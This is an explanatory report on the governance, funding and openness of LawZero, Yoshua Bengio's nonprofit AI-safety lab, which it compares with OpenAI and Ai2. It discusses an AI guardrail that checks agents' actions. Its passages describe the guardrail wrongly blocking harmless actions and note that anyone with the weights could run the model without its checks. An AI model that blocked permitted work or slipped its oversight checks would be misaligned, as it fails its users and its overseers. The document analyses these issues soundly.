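Whether to release a model's weights also depends on what is already available. If anyone can download an equally capable model, withholding another one does little for safety and leaves users with less choice. If the model is the first of its kind, a delay could give defenders time to prepare. The developer might offer hosted access first and release the weights several months later. The delay helps most against cyberattacks, because software companies can use those months to fix the weaknesses the model finds. It helps much less against biological weapons, since developing and distributing a vaccine could take far longer.

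## How LawZero's nonprofit status, funding and openness work

LawZero has no shareholders, so nobody can collect its profits or sell a stake in it to a technology company. This removes one reason to rush a product to market. But LawZero can still choose not to share its work, and most of its money may soon come from two governments that have their own aims.

### What nonprofit status leaves open

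Many Canadian nonprofits are "non-share" corporations, which have members instead of shareholders, according to the Council on Foundations' *Nonprofit Law in Canada* (2026). They can charge for their products and earn a profit, but must put it towards their purposes, according to the online guide sectorsource.ca.

The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) calls LawZero "a Canadian nonprofit corporation". It does not specify whether LawZero incorporated under federal or provincial law, or whether it is also a registered charity.

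LawZero's legal status would affect what happens to its assets if it closed. A registered charity's remaining assets have to go to other charities or similar bodies. Federal law sets the same rule for nonprofits that receive more than C$10,000 a year in public donations and government grants, so it would cover LawZero if it incorporated federally. The rule does not stop a nonprofit from selling or licensing its technology while it is operating.

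A nonprofit could build a working guardrail, license it exclusively to one frontier AI company for C$1 billion, and spend all the money on research. No owner would profit, but every other company's customers would go without the guardrail. A nonprofit can also keep its results secret, let a large donor choose its projects, or set up a for-profit subsidiary.

### How OpenAI changed

OpenAI has done several of these things. It began in December 2015 as a nonprofit whose founders wanted to work without having to generate a financial return. They encouraged researchers to publish and promised to share any patents with the world. They announced US$1 billion in pledges, but donations came to only about US$130 million, far less than frontier research turned out to cost. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit, that could take money from investors. The first investors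 could earn at most 100 times what they put in.

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board. The directors had the legal power to remove him, but they could not run the organisation without its staff and its investors' money.

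In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending its nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In October 2025 it completed a restructuring that turned the business into a public benefit corporation and ended the cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the corporation's directors. It held about 26% of the shares after the restructuring, slightly less than Microsoft.

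OpenAI became more secretive even though its nonprofit stayed in control throughout. In 2019 it released the weights of its language model GPT-2, after delaying the largest version for several months. A year later it offered GPT-3 only as a hosted service. When it launched GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training data, citing competition and safety. It released open-weight models again in August 2025, but kept its most capable ones closed.

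When LawZero launched, Bengio told the Financial Times that he doubted OpenAI would keep to its original mission. He argued that companies need investors to grow quickly, and investors want a return. LawZero will also need far more money than donors have given it, but it has announced no for-profit subsidiary and has turned to governments instead of investors. This avoids the pressure to earn a return for as long as governments are willing to fund it.

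LawZero could make it harder for future leaders to follow OpenAI's path. Its articles of incorporation could forbid exclusive licences, or require an outside body to approve any transfer of its technology. It could also publish its work under an open licence, which is harder to undo than a promise. A later board could stop releasing new versions, but people who already had the old ones could keep using and sharing them.

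### Who controls the board

LawZero (2026) announced its board in January, seven months after its launch. The six directors are:

- Maria Eitel, the chair, who founded the Nike Foundation;
- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who once sat on California's Supreme Court and now heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace;
- the historian Yuval Noah Harari;
- Sir John Rose, a former chief executive of Rolls-Royce;
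- Valérie Pisano, chief executive of Mila;
- Bengio, who is also LawZero's co-president and scientific director.

A separate Global Advisory Council has two members, former prime ministers Stefan Löfven of Sweden and Jacinda Ardern of New Zealand. Council members are unpaid, according to LawZero's *Rt. Hon. Dame Jacinda Ardern, Former Prime Minister of New Zealand* (2026). The board and the council are supposed to oversee strategy and keep LawZero committed to developing AI as a global public good.

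The board was also meant to spend its first year raising money and planning how to get computing power. This work can conflict with protecting the mission. For example, if a funder offered C$50 million on condition that LawZero keep its results private for two years, the directors responsible for raising money would also have to decide whether to refuse the money.

LawZero named a recruitment firm, a consultancy and a law firm that helped with the board appointments, but did not say who appointed the directors or who can remove them. Under federal law, a nonprofit corporation's members elect its directors and can vote to remove them. LawZero has not identified its members in its announcements. If the directors are the only members, as in many small nonprofits, nobody outside the board can vote to elect or remove a director. If Bengio were the only member, he could replace the other five directors.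 Anthropic, a for-profit company, has been more open about who controls its board, disclosing that a trust can elect most of the directors.

Four of the six directors have no other announced role at LawZero or Mila, so they could outvote Bengio and Pisano. Pisano could have a conflict of interest because Mila is LawZero's operating partner and LawZero's office is in Mila's building. Mila also has a partnership with 5C and Hypertec, the two data-centre companies that will help supply LawZero's computing. These ties are not evidence of wrongdoing, and they are natural for an organisation that began inside Mila. A director in Pisano's position would normally step aside from votes on contracts between LawZero and Mila.

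Bengio's other roles raise a similar issue. The Government of Canada (2025) announced that he would sit on the advisory board of a British-led programme that funds research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, writes that the programme has since funded a LawZero project that Bengio leads. Kahl objects that nobody checks how his roles fit together, though each may have proper rules, but does not argue that any single role is improper. As co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, Bengio advises governments on AI's dangers while LawZero asks governments to pay for a remedy. The same expertise qualifies him for both roles, but the overlap makes public rules on conflicts of interest more important.

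### Where the money comes from

LawZero began with philanthropic money and moved towards public money in little more than a year.

| Date | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Donors before and at launch | About US$30 million |
| August 2025 | Gates Foundation | Undisclosed; total raised passed US$35 million |
| February 2026 | Canada, in a letter of intent | No figure announced |
| July 2026 | NVIDIA | Donated computing, size undisclosed |
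| September 2026 | Canada and Germany | Up to C$300 million |

The first donors included the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Schmidt Sciences and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation also contributed, according to LawZero. Bengio expected this money to fund about 18 months of basic research, which would have lasted until the end of 2026.

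LawZero (2025) said the Gates Foundation's grant would pay for algorithms and safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. The grant was probably about US$5 million or less, judging by the totals in The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*.

Some of these funders also have interests in the companies that LawZero hopes to influence. Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic, and NVIDIA sells chips to the frontier AI companies and has invested in several of them. Tallinn's donations fit his long record of funding work on AI risk, and NVIDIA gains from any research that uses its chips. But a funder's interests could cause trouble later, for instance if LawZero recommended limits on AI chip sales while relying on NVIDIA for free computing.

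On 14 February 2026, Canada and Germany signed a declaration that named LawZero's kind of research as a possible area of cooperation. Five days later, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that Ottawa had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer" of LawZero. LawZero was then starting a campaign to raise money for a staff of more than 200, according to *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* (Hemmadi, 2026).

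The two governments announced the funding of up to C$300 million on 16 September. Fortin (2026) reports in *ALL IN 2026* that the money will pay for more researchers and large-scale computing, part of it in Canada, and that LawZero also plans an office in Berlin. Fortin does not report how the two countries will divide the cost, when they will pay, or what LawZero must do to receive the full amount.

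If the governments pay the full C$300 million, they will provide most of LawZero's money, about 86% without counting NVIDIA's donation or any gifts since August 2025. This counts the US$35 million from donors as C$49 million, at an exchange rate of C$1.40 to the US dollar.

### Whether LawZero can stay independent of governments

At its launch, LawZero said that its nonprofit structure would insulate it from "market and government pressures". On its homepage in December 2026, LawZero mentioned only "market pressures" and thanked its "government partners". A World Economic Forum profile of Bengio had already used a version of the shorter wording in July, before the September funding, so the change is weak evidence about LawZero's motives.

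Nonprofit status gives an organisation no special protection from a government that provides most of its funding. If the C$300 million arrives in instalments, Canada or Germany could delay one without giving any orders. Canada might ask LawZero to build a tool for its intelligence agencies before finishing a public safety test. LawZero could refuse, but it would then have to consider how to pay its staff if the next instalment came late. Having two government funders helps only a little. Germany could object if Canada asked for something that benefited Canada alone, but it might well agree to a request that served both.

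Solomon has described LawZero partly as a national asset. In a statement quoted in BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026), he said investing in Scientist AI will strengthen "Canada's sovereign AI capacity" and help ensure that the next generation of AI is built "on Canadian terms". The February declaration came with a new Sovereign Technology Alliance, through which Canada and Germany want to reduce their dependence on foreign technology.

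This language can be compatible with a global public good. Canada can own the data centre and still let the world use the research done there, much as a national laboratory can develop a vaccine and publish the formula. The two would conflict if "Canadian terms" meant that Canadian and German companies got the technology first, or that the two governments could decide which other countries could use it. A country like Kenya would then depend on Canada and Germany instead of California, which it might prefer, but it would still have no say.

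Public money is arguably the right source for this work. Companies have little reason to fund enough safety research. Donors can fill part of the gap, but they choose their causes privately and can withdraw at any time. Governments can raise much larger sums through taxes, and voters can remove them. Governments also do not need LawZero to make a profit, so it can give its results away. Bengio's 2023 plan for a network of public-good laboratories relied mostly on government funding for similar reasons.

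The argument is strongest when the funding contract specifies who may use the results. Canada and Germany could require LawZero to publish its safety methods, offer its guardrail to every country on equal terms, and publicly explain any decision to withhold something dangerous. Fortin reports no terms on intellectual property or access. If the contract contains none, LawZero will decide how much of the work taxpayers fund becomes a global public good.

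### What LawZero has shared so far

LawZero has shared its ideas but very little that other people can run. Its *Research* page has papers and a non-technical overview of Scientist AI, but no code, training data, weights or benchmarks. LawZero has made no known binding commitment to release these later. The organisation is young and has not finished Scientist AI, so it may have little to release yet.

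Bengio expects the board to help decide how to share the work and with whom, so that it does not become "a tool of domination", as he told Goldman. This risk is a reasonable argument against promising to publish everything, but LawZero could still publish the rules it will use to decide, such as which kinds of results it will always release and who has to approve an exception.

The Gates Foundation's grant to LawZero may come with obligations. The foundation normally requires grantees to widely share what they learn and to make products affordable for people in developing countries. LawZero did not mention any such terms when it announced the grant.

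The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started in Seattle in 2014, shows how much more a nonprofit can release. Ai2 publishes the weights, training data and code for its OLMo language models, along with intermediate versions saved during training. Its licences let others use and change the models, including commercially.

| | LawZero | Ai2, for its OLMo models |
|---|---|---|
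| Papers | Yes | Yes |
| Code | None on its research page | Yes |
| Training data | None on its research page | Yes |
| Weights | None on its research page | Yes |

LawZero's researchers have also benefited from this openness. In one experiment, they altered the internal activity of Ai2's Olmo, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models while the models read a text, by switching off parts of that activity or adding random noise. They then asked the models which sentence the researchers had disturbed. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. The experiment requires access to a model's inner workings, which an ordinary customer of a hosted model does not have.

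Ai2 also shows that public and corporate money can pay for open work. In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation and NVIDIA together committed US$152 million to an Ai2-led project to build fully open AI models for science. The funders knew from the start that the models would be open.

Ai2 is an imperfect example for LawZero to follow because its systems are less capable than frontier models, so releasing them is less dangerous. LawZero hopes to build something as intelligent as possible, and anyone with the weights could run the Predictor without its guardrail. That is a strong reason to delay or refuse to release the most capable weights, but a much weaker reason to withhold benchmarks, small experimental models or the code that checks an agent's actions. Outside researchers could use these to look for mistakes before anyone relied on the full system.

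### Whether companies would adopt Scientist AI

LawZero's work will reduce the risk from today's agents only if the companies that build them use it. Catherine Saine, LawZero's vice-president of development and operations, told Patriquin that it might work with companies such as Cohere, a Toronto developer of AI for businesses, to build its methods into their models. LawZero might eventually offer its own model as an alternative to ChatGPT or Claude. A partnership with Cohere could show that the method works in real products, but it would not cover the most capable agents, which other companies build.

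Companies have some commercial reasons to want a guardrail. Patriquin reports that major insurers have been reluctant to cover losses caused by AI. An insurer might cover a business if its AI agents had to pass an independent check before moving money or changing medical records. Precedence Research, a market research firm, predicts that annual sales of products that manage AI risk and security will reach US$21 billion by 2035. Much of that market has little to do with preventing catastrophes.

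A frontier AI company would also have reasons to refuse the guardrail. Checking every action takes computing time and slows the agent down, and the guardrail will sometimes block harmless actions. If a company's agents take a million harmless actions a day and the guardrail wrongly blocks one in a thousand, customers will face 1,000 needless interruptions a day. The company could reduce that number by allowing riskier actions, but this would also let more harmful ones through. Competition makes this tempting, especially if a rival's agents have no such checks.

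For this reason, the terms on which companies adopt the guardrail matter as much as how many adopt it. If LawZero gave it away with no conditions, more companies might use it, but each could choose its own settings and still advertise the guardrail's name. A licence could cap the level of risk, require outside audits and forbid companies from switching off the checks for favoured customers. A powerful company could reject those terms and build its own version from the published papers. LawZero would have more bargaining power if regulators or insurers required an independent guardrail, because a company could not then avoid the checks by building its own.

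Selling a guardrail could also create a conflict of interest for LawZero. If it depended on licence fees from a few large companies, it might hesitate to say publicly that one of them was using the product badly. Sam Ramadori, LawZero's co-president and executive director, told Patriquin that he does not measure success by revenue. He said his staff would still be "opening champagne bottles" if other companies' models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product.
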